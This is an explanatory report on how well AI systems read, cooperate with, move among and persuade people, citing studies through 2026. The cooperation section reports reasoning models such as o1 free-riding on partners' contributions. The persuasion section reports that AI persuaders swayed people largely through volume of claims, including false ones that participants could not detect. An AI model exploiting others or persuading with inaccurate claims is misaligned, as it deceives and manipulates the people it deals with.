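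A model can also correctly infer what someone knows and then fail to use that inference. Yuling Gu and colleagues tested this in 2024 with very short stories. In one, a woman in a supermarket picks up a sealed tube of crisps that have gone mouldy and walks to the till. GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that people in such stories didn't know about the problem. But it correctly predicted what they would do next only 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, and correctly judged whether their behaviour was reasonable in just 15.3% of cases. It apparently treated paying for the crisps as unreasonable, even though it had answered that the shopper didn't know they were mouldy.

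When Gu and colleagues reminded GPT-4o of its earlier answer and told it to think about what the person knew, the two scores rose to 93.5% and 94.7%. So on this kind of task, reasoning explicitly in steps makes a model considerably better at understanding people.

### The NICE benchmark

Most of these tests examine one ability at a time. Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to cover social intelligence as a whole in *NICE*. With the help of 23 experts, they divided it into 11 abilities, then wrote 137 questions set in everyday Chinese life. Each question describes a situation and offers three responses, which the person or model has to rank from best to worst. Only a completely correct ranking counts, so random guessing among the six possible orders would score about 17%.

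Five leading models from the spring of 2026 averaged 75.1%, and 14 university-educated Chinese adults averaged 70.4%. The models' advantage was uneven across abilities, as this selection shows.

| Ability | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | 72.6% | 90.0% |
| Using emotional information | 82.7% | 95.6% |
| Perceiving social cues | 66.7% | 78.9% |
| Inferring unstated thoughts and needs | 81.5% | 80.6% |
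| Sociocultural knowledge | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| Communication | 51.8% | 42.8% |

Of these abilities, inferring unstated thoughts and needs is the closest to mental-state reasoning, and people and models scored about the same on it. People were clearly ahead only in communication, where the best three people beat the models by about 24 percentage points.

One communication question about a first meeting includes bowing at 180 degrees as a possible response. About 71% of the human participants ranked this last. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked it second every time, and GPT-5.5 explained that the bow expressed politeness. One human participant called it implausible. A person would have to fold completely in half to do it, which a learner with a body can learn without being taught.

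Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had the highest overall scores but the lowest communication scores, while Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest overall score and the highest communication score. Asking again didn't help much, since the models usually got a given communication question right on all three attempts or wrong on all three.

But there were only 12 communication questions, spread over six narrower skills, so one or two odd questions could change the results. On keeping up a conversation over several turns, Claude got every question right and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus got every question wrong. The human sample was also small, at fourteen people, and none of them had to be a skilled communicator. NICE supports the modest conclusion that good models now match or beat educated adults at choosing sensible responses to written questions. As Qi and colleagues acknowledge, such questions can't capture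 a live exchange, where people have to come up with their own responses instead of choosing from three.

### Does thinking longer make people selfish?

In Gu's stories, explicit reasoning made a model better at understanding people. It might still make a model worse at getting on with them, if the reasoning leads to the conclusion that selfishness is advantageous. Psychologists first raised this worry about people.

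They usually study it with a public goods game. Each of *N* players receives *e* points and decides how many, *c*, to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the total in the pot, *C*, by α and shares it equally, so a player ends up with

(*e* − *c*) + α*C*/*N*

For each point a player contributes, they get back α/*N*. With four players and a pot that doubles, that is half a point, so the player loses half a point overall while the group gains one. If each player starts with 100 points and everyone contributes everything, they all finish with 200. But a player who keeps their points while the other three contribute everything finishes with 250.

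In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who decided quickly in such games contributed more. People told to decide within ten seconds also contributed more than people told to wait at least that long. The researchers concluded that our first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes us greedier. If so, intuition would be good for social life for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

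Twenty-one laboratories repeated one of the time-pressure experiments and published the results together in 2017. Across all participants, people under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than people who had to wait. In the same analysis of the original data, people under time pressure had contributed 8.6 points more.

But about two-thirds of the people under time pressure failed to answer in time. The 2012 study had excluded such people, and when the laboratories did the same, the effect reappeared, at about 10 points.

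Leaving people out of an analysis can create a false effect. Suppose half the population are quick deciders who always contribute 80% of their money, and the other half are slow deciders who always contribute 40%. Time pressure doesn't change what anyone gives, so the average is 60% with or without it. But if the researchers drop everyone who missed the deadline, only the quick deciders remain in the hurried group, and its average rises to 80%. The group that had to wait keeps nearly everyone and stays at 60%. Hurrying then appears to have raised contributions by 20 percentage points.

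In 2020 Amanda Kvarven and colleagues pooled 82 experiments on intuition and cooperation, with more than 29,000 participants. They found that intuition made people slightly more cooperative overall, but this effect depended entirely on six experiments that told people to rely on emotion instead of reason. Participants in those six may well have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. This leaves little reason to believe that thinking in itself makes people less cooperative.

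### Reasoning models in cooperation games

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, whose title comes from Rand's paper, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether reasoning makes language models selfish. In a one-off public goods game with the payoffs described above, OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to reason through five or six steps before choosing, its cooperation fell by about 60%. With 15 steps, it contributed in a third of the trials.

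They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies. They also used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
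| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 96 | 93 |

Cooperation dropped sharply in the OpenAI and Google models when they reasoned. But Claude hardly changed when it reasoned, and DeepSeek-V3 was already uncooperative without reasoning. So reasoning doesn't always make a model selfish, and a model can be selfish without it. In the experiment with added steps, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to "ensure self-interest". A step like that would tend to make the model keep its points.

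Selfishness reduced a group's earnings over repeated rounds. Li and Shirado had groups of four models play ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding on their contributions, and the partners contributed less over time.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each per round. At the start of every round, each copy chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and one whose members could not. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed a quarter of its tokens or less 69% of the time, which the older models never did. It contributed 5.4 tokens on average, compared with 18.7 for Meta's Llama 3.3, an ordinary language model,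 and 18.3 for people in the experiment on which the game was based.

To keep order, the people used about five punishments for every three rewards, while every model rewarded more often than it punished.

One result in the same study goes against its title. The average contribution of OpenAI's o3-mini rose with its reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. If reasoning itself corrupted a model, more reasoning should have lowered its contributions. However, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the high-effort version only once, and it earned the least of the three, partly because it handed out more punishments.

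Contributing everything doesn't show that a player is good with people, either. In Li and Shirado's one-off games, players know nothing about each other and can't be sure they'll meet again, so many decent people would keep some of their points. Someone who cooperates no matter what is easy to exploit, and a manager who gave in to every demand would soon have a miserable team. A better test is whether a player can tell when cooperation is worthwhile.

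On that test, newer reasoning models do well. de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 cooperated 52% to 57% of the time overall. They cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner but 18% with an exploitative one. The older models without built-in reasoning had cooperated with generous partners 74% of the time.

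The models also played a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for a player whatever the partner does, so a player who understands the payoffs should always cooperate. The newer models cooperated every time, but the older models did so only about 60% of the time. GPT-4o, for example, defected because its partner had a competitive reputation. A cautious person does the same in a real dilemma, but it is pointless in this game. Here the older models were the ones that harmed themselves, by applying a familiar pattern where it didn't fit.

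De Melo and colleagues stress that the newer models differ from the older ones in training data and safety training as well as reasoning. When the researchers reduced the amount of thinking, the newer models still beat the older ones in the harmony game. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers need to switch it on and off in a single model.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) comes closest to a replication of the 2025 studies. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games, ten of which measured cooperation. The large drops in cooperation reported in 2025 had almost disappeared. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 28.5% and 26.5%. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than its ordinary model V3, at 36.6% compared with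 31.0%.

Cooperation depended much more on which company built a model than on whether the model reasoned. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People fall in the middle, cooperating about 37% of the time in one-off prisoner's dilemmas, although most of the models' games lasted several rounds. Rates also changed within a few releases from the same company, rising from 8.3% to 56.8% over successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash and falling over successive versions of OpenAI's smallest models. This suggests that how often a model cooperates depends largely on choices its developers made in training, perhaps without intending this effect.

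The models also behaved very differently from each other in the last round, when a selfish player defects because nobody can retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of cases in the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, well above the 10% to 20% that Affonso gives for people. A partner who knew which model they were playing could take advantage of this, and a person who had come to trust Gemini over nine rounds would be surprised when it defected in the tenth.

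Other work also gives little support to a simple rule about reasoning. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of newer models and prompts. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), models with reasoning switched off almost always cooperated in some games, but in others their behaviour varied greatly from one run to the next.

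All these figures depend heavily on how the researchers set up the game. Llama 3.3 cooperated 100% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse* and gave 94% of its tokens to the common pot in Guzman Piedrahita's game. In Affonso's games it cooperated only 20% of the time, and did so more often after its partner had defected than after its partner had cooperated. An employer who wants to know whether a model will deal fairly with colleagues should therefore test it on something close to the job, since its behaviour in one game doesn't predict its behaviour in another.

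## How well do machines read people and move among them?

A written test gives a model cues that somebody has already noticed and decided matter, such as a woman answering in a flat voice and looking away. The manager in the meeting had to pick them out himself from everything else he could see and hear.

People still do better than the models researchers have tried on video tests of this ability. But driverless cars, which have to move among people all day, crash much less often than human drivers.

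### Will this person use the tray?

In *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning*, Lorenzo-Louis, Luvison and Ivaldi (2026) asked people and models to predict whether someone filmed by a robot would use its tray within the next two seconds. The robot, Shelfy, stands still, holds the tray and films everything around it. The study used 100 clips from its camera, each following one person. In 25 clips, the person went on to take something from the tray or put something on it, and the clip stopped about a second beforehand. In the other 75, the person never used the tray, and the clip stopped when they were closest to it, so being nearby wasn't enough to reveal the answer.

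Someone who always answered "no" would be right 75% of the time and be no help to the robot. The researchers therefore relied mainly on a score called F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that were right) with recall (the share of actual tray users who got a "yes"):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, predicted that about 24 people would use the tray, and 14 of them did. Its precision was 14/24 ≈ 0.58 and its recall was 14/25 = 0.56, which gives an F1 of 0.57. Always predicting "no" would score 0, while always predicting "yes" would score 0.40, with a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1.

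| Who judged | What they had to go on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Video | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| People | Moving stick figure on a still picture | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | One close-up image | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Video and a close-up image | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| ST-GCN, a small network trained for this task | Moving stick figure | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
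| Qwen3.8-Max | Video | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Anyone who always says "yes" | Nothing | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

People did much better with video than with a stick figure, because they could see where someone was looking and whether their hands were full. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did worse with video, and its score fell from 0.57 to 0.47. With video, the models often relied only on whether the person was approaching, so they answered "yes" for many people who were just walking past.

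Explicit reasoning helped the models. Without it, the smallest Qwen model answered "no" to almost everyone, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score on video fell from 0.47 to 0.42. Increasing Qwen3.8-Max's reasoning limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) raised its score from 0.48 to 0.51. So the models fell short because they reasoned about the wrong things or hadn't seen the right ones, not because they reasoned about something people do by intuition.

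The gap of 0.20 is a rough estimate. Only five people judged the videos, and the best scored 0.90, well above the average. There were only 25 tray users, so missing one lowers recall by 4 percentage points. The test included no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, the two Gemini models were cheaper, faster versions, and the usual limit of 1,024 tokens is small for a reasoning model.

Speed would also be a problem on a real robot. The best model took 3.4 seconds per clip, by which time the person would already have reached the tray. ST-GCN needed five thousandths of a second once other software had extracted the stick figure. Conversation allows even less time. In 2009 Tanya Stivers and colleagues studied ten languages and found that people typically start to answer a question about a fifth of a second after it ends.

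### Twelve numbers about two bodies

*Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from Johns Hopkins University, suggests what the models may be missing. It used 250 three-second clips of everyday social actions. Viewers rated each clip on things such as how much the people in it faced each other, whether they were communicating, and how pleasant the scene was.

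The researchers ran the clips through more than 350 networks and recorded each network's internal activity, rather than asking the networks these questions. They used 200 of the clips to fit a simple formula that predicted the average human rating from that activity, then tested it on the other 50. If the formula works on those, the network contains the relevant information in a form that is easy to use.

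Many image models predicted ratings of scene size about as well as anyone could expect, but image and video models did much worse on social questions. Language models were better at predicting whether people were acting together, but they worked from sentences written by people who had watched the clips, so they didn't have to interpret the video themselves. Popular Science's *AI still can't beat humans at reading social cues* notes that some of the models were several years old and that the study left out the latest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

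Qin and Isik (2025), in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, suspected that people rely on where bodies are and which way they face, and that most vision networks don't represent this information clearly. They used software to estimate the positions of 45 points on each person's body in the same clips. These positions predicted how directly people faced each other better than 99% of the vision networks, and whether they were physically doing something together better than 98%.

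Qin and Isik then reduced the 270 coordinates for each pair of people to 12 numbers, which described each person's position in three dimensions and the direction they faced. The predictions were almost as good, with the correlation falling by only 0.03 on average. When they also left out depth, the correlation was 0.29 lower than with the full set of points.

Part of this is unsurprising, since anyone who knows which way two people are facing can work out whether they face each other. But adding the 12 numbers to the vision networks also improved their predictions of whether people were communicating, raising the correlation by 0.15 on average. This kind of perception seems to rely heavily on a few simple cues, as Gigerenzer would expect. Software can get these cues from ordinary video, so a machine doesn't need a body to use them.

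Position and direction don't reveal motives, though. A machine could tell from these numbers that the colleague had turned away from the manager, but not whether she was furious or had just remembered an email.

### Who is looking at whom?

*Before Words, Beyond Speech*, by Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues (2026), introduces NEST, a test that uses 1,208 clips of young children with adults or with each other. Each clip lasts about 12 seconds, and the annotators worked without sound. The table compares people with Qwen3.5 27B, the model with the highest overall score, on the public part of the test.

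| Question | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Where is this? | 90.6% | 94.9% |
| What is the main activity? | 67.8% | 83.4% |
| Which object has someone's attention? | 88.7% | 91.7% |
| Are people sharing attention? | 93.2% | 62.0% |
| What happens at a given moment? | 95.3% | 67.3% |
| What caused a reaction? | 86.1% | 76.7% |
| What did an action lead to? | 94.0% | 58.3% |
| Overall | 87.5% | 76.0% |

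The model was better than people at describing the setting, and slightly better at saying what someone was attending to. It was far worse at recognising when people were attending to something together, which requires combining one person's gaze with another's. Models in general did worse on very brief actions and often missed one child's reaction to another. If a model gets the setting right, a user may not realise that it has misunderstood what is happening between people.

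Models may also guess a correct answer from the setting without following the people. In *GRASP*, Kim, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to train models not to do this. They assembled 290,000 questions about gaze and gestures such as pointing from 46,000 videos. During training, a model received a reward for correct answers and an extra one if its reasoning referred to the right people. The extra reward improved scores on the researchers' own test without lowering performance on related ones. But software detected the gazes and gestures behind the questions, and people checked only a sample, so some of the software's mistakes may be in both the training and test data.

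Human judgements can also be used to train models. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) showed 245 people three clips at a time and collected 49,484 choices of the odd one out. They then adjusted less than 2% of the parameters in several video models so that clips people considered similar would have similar representations in the models.

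Before this training, one of the models, V-JEPA 2.1, explained 5.8% of the variation in people's judgements of the similarity of clips it hadn't trained on. Afterwards it explained 16.5%, close to the estimated maximum of 21.3%, which is low because people's judgements vary so much. Training the same model on similarities between written captions raised its score only to 12.3%, so people's choices contained information that the captions lacked. The trained models also gave more weight to faces, gaze and interacting bodies. The participants were recruited through an American university and were 19 or 20 on average, so the models learned which scenes seem alike to young Americans.

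These gains suggest that the gap comes at least partly from training data, and that a modest amount of the right data can narrow it. Neither the tray study nor NEST included the strongest models of late 2026, which may already have narrowed the gap. But Humanity's First Exam did include leading models, and visual perception was still the most common source of error.

The tests with silent clips also leave out the voice, which may be the best clue to someone's feelings. In 2017 the psychologist Michael Kraus reported that people judged others' emotions more accurately from the voice alone than from voice and face together. A good score on silent clips would therefore show little about how well a machine could interpret the flat tone of the colleague's "It's fine."

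### Driverless cars and human drivers

A driver constantly faces questions like the one about the tray, such as whether a man will step off the kerb or a cyclist is about to turn. Dreyfus thought that only a driver who had watched many pedestrians could predict them well, but a car company can collect that kind of experience too. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is about 350 times as far as a person would drive in sixty years at 13,000 miles a year.

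The main peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. It covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, it found that the cars had 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had.

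Waymo's later figures, which cover nearly five times the distance, are similar. The company compares its crashes with any reported injury to what it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
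| Involving only one vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |

Waymo has an interest in these results, so independent studies are valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the data covered few miles, the two rates were about the same.

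This comparison is hard to make fairly. Until 2025 the companies had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside while entering a car park, whereas around half of all crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues read descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies' cars, judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one, and kept only 22%. Another team might have kept a different share.

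The independent study also provides little evidence about how safely the cars drive around people outside vehicles, and the best evidence on that still comes from Waymo itself. In the study, Waymo's driverless cars had one qualifying crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Their crash rate with cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anything from 62% lower to more than three times as high.

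Other companies mostly don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) therefore compares the kinds of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have, rather than how many. The share of crashes in which one car turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. In same-direction sideswipes, the driverless car was standing still 65% of the time, compared with 6% for a human-driven car. It seems that driverless cars are often waiting when another vehicle hits them.

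The companies write the crash descriptions, however, and their wording affects anyone who relies on them. Jang had a language model sort the descriptions by type of crash and by which vehicle hit the other. The location of the damage showed that the driverless car hit the other vehicle in 26 cases, but the model classified only seven of those that way. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on separately recorded facts, while Teoh and colleagues had to depend on the written descriptions.

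### Safe driving without much insight

These results are good evidence that a machine can move safely among people, but weaker evidence that it understands them. A car that has sensors facing every direction and brakes early can avoid hitting a hesitating pedestrian without inferring why the pedestrian is hesitating. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of single-vehicle crashes was 85% lower than human drivers'. Many such crashes happen because a driver is drunk, tired or going too fast, and avoiding them takes no skill at reading others.

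Teoh and colleagues also note that the human average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it understates how well people can drive. A Streetsblog USA (2026) headline calls the human safety bar "way too low". The average driver is the relevant comparison for a person choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi, but judging whether machines can match the best human judgement requires a comparison with sober, attentive drivers.

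Waymo's staff can advise a car remotely when its software has low confidence in what to do, so the cars' record partly reflects human judgement.

### When the cars misread a scene

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would keep walking across the road. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The human safety driver, who was looking at her phone, would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road.

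In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, and fled the scene. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software then classified the impact as a side collision, for which the usual response was to pull over, so the car moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. Almost any person who had just seen someone disappear under the car would have kept it stopped.

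Waymo's cars have made stranger but less harmful mistakes. In late 2025 the Austin school district complained that the cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about twenty times in a few months. Human drivers do this too, often from impatience, but most know that a stopped bus means children may be about to cross. Waymo recalled its software to fix the problem, and CBT News mentions "a string of recent recalls" at the company.

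That December, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Drivers at a junction without working lights have to work out whose turn it is, often with a look or a wave. Waymo's cars got through thousands of these junctions, but sometimes they sent the company's staff a request to confirm it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that the replies were late, and some cars sat blocking the road.

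It isn't always clear that a person would have done better. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle, that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6, and that an attentive person would have hit the child at a higher speed.

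### How a safer driver can make worse mistakes

A low average crash rate is compatible with very bad performance in rare situations. Suppose that, in every million ordinary situations, a person has 10 crashes and a machine has 2. In odd situations, such as a person under the car, the person has 100 crashes per million and the machine has 1,000. These numbers are invented. The overall rate is

(share of ordinary situations × ordinary rate) + (share of odd situations × odd rate)

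If one situation in 1,000 is odd, the machine's rate is 0.999 × 2 + 0.001 × 1,000 ≈ 3.0.

| Crashes per million situations | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations | 10 | 2 |
| Odd situations | 100 | 1,000 |
| Overall, if 1 in 1,000 is odd | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| Overall, if 1 in 100 is odd | 10.9 | 12.0 |

In the third row, the machine has 70% fewer crashes than the person overall, but ten times as many in odd situations. A third of its crashes happen in those situations, compared with about 1% of the person's. So people who read about the machine's crashes would often see mistakes they can't imagine making, and might wrongly conclude that it was the more dangerous driver.

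The last row shows why a good record in one place may not carry over to another. If odd situations became ten times as common, as they could in a city with unfamiliar road customs or during a blackout, the machine would lose its advantage even if it handled each kind of situation as well as before. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies' cars.

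Machines of the same kind also tend to fail together. Human drivers have different weaknesses, so an unfamiliar scene rarely confuses all of them at once, but every car in a fleet may run the same software. A company can correct a fault in all its cars with one update, though, while each new human driver has to learn about stopped school buses separately. If an AI that advised thousands of managers mistook a certain kind of silence for agreement, it would do so in thousands of offices until somebody noticed, but one update could then correct the mistake in all of them.

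## Can AI out-persuade and out-negotiate skilled people?

Persuading someone requires changing what they think or do, whereas a driverless car can do its job by keeping out of people's way. In a negotiation, the other person is also trying to change what you think or do. The manager would need to both persuade and negotiate to get his angry colleague to stay for the handover.

AI systems now beat skilled people at persuasion, at least in text conversations between strangers. There is much less evidence on negotiation, and in the best direct comparison, AI and trained people performed about equally well.

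### Debating champions against chatbots

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards that gives a favorable result.

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a position on UK policy. Each then had a text conversation with a person or an AI system that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. A persuader's effect is how much further opinions shifted than in the control group.

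The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, with instructions to persuade by giving information. They faced four groups of people:

- 132 ordinary online workers.
- 87 of the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament that 1,154 people had entered.
- 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research on them.
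- 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

The last three groups competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
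| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Practice and talent matter, since the debaters had nearly twice the effect of the random laypeople. But the AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each person in the first two experiments, because a group average could hide one or two brilliant individuals. The best person's effect was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average.

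Forty-three of the debaters then came back for eight hours with a coaching tool meant to help them catch up. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, and showed them how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts in them. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough to be chance, and the AI in the same experiment still led by 4.1 points.

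### Raising money for Save the Children

People can change a rating on a scale without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment used money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Others first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

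Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence. The difference was 10.8 pence in the paper's first version, which Clark's newsletter *Import AI 462* covered.

This is a striking result against professional fundraisers, though they weren't working in their usual conditions. Street fundraisers normally talk to people face to face and ask them to give their own money. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than signing up to pay £10 a month.

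### Making the AI type like a person

The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. To test how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to match the debaters on both.

Delaying the replies was simple, but models are bad at keeping to a word limit. The researchers therefore reset the limit every day, so that the average would come out right by the end:

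new limit = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the average length they wanted, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of conversations already finished. Suppose they wanted an average of 51 words, and the model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations. The new limit would be (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45 words.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
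|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

(The elite debaters are 6.0 points behind here, and not 4.6, because this table compares them only with the AI in their own experiment.)

The restriction wiped out the AI's lead. It did exactly as well as the coached debaters, to within a tenth of a point.

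Hackenburg and colleagues think the lead came from facts. They used software to count the checkable claims, such as a statistic about rents, in each conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of these claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

The claims didn't have to be true to persuade. Counting only the accurate ones predicted persuasion less well, at 75%. Participants could also barely tell when claims were false. Their sense that a partner had made things up had a correlation of 0.05 with the share of that partner's claims that were false.

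This explanation is plausible but not proven. Nobody randomly assigned persuaders to make more or fewer claims, and there were only 13 groups. The restriction also changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

### Is that social skill or sheer output?

If the AI's lead came from presenting more facts, it is weak evidence that the AI understood anybody. Few people would consider a manager socially gifted for winning an argument by reciting 37 facts in 15 minutes. As with Waymo's cars, a machine can get a good result with people without much insight into them.

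But the restricted AI's performance does suggest skill. It matched some of the best debaters in the world when its replies were about as long as theirs, even though they had spent eight hours studying how to beat it. A system that could only pile up facts should have done badly with room for only two or three sentences.

The debaters may still have used their material better than the AI did. Coaching raised the number of claims they made by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a new total of between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and only tied with them. In a comparison that adjusted for the number of claims, people were 1.4 points ahead of AI across all the conversations, though this could be chance. Perhaps people more often picked the right fact for the person they were talking to.

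The human persuaders reported relying more on social methods (stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening) than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, although people who have just been persuaded may rate their partner highly on everything.

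The results might be quite different in speech. The debaters' 54 words in 95 seconds come to about 34 words a minute, while people talk at roughly 150. A talking AI couldn't go much faster than that and still be understood, so it would lose most of its advantage in volume. The restricted AI's results suggest that the outcome might then be close to a tie, before counting any effect of a face and a tone of voice. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this, but they cite recent studies in which video added little to the persuasiveness of political messages.

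### Ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of those from the first three experiments re-rated their opinions, typically ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision made about four and a half months later.

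So one conversation with a very persuasive machine has little lasting effect. The small effect that remained suggests that some participants had really changed their minds and weren't just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

The experiments also leave out much of ordinary persuasion. All the participants had signed up for paid surveys and sat through 15 minutes of argument, which few voters would do for a campaign. The chat software slowed the human persuaders by stopping them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. Experienced salespeople and politicians might also do better than debaters.

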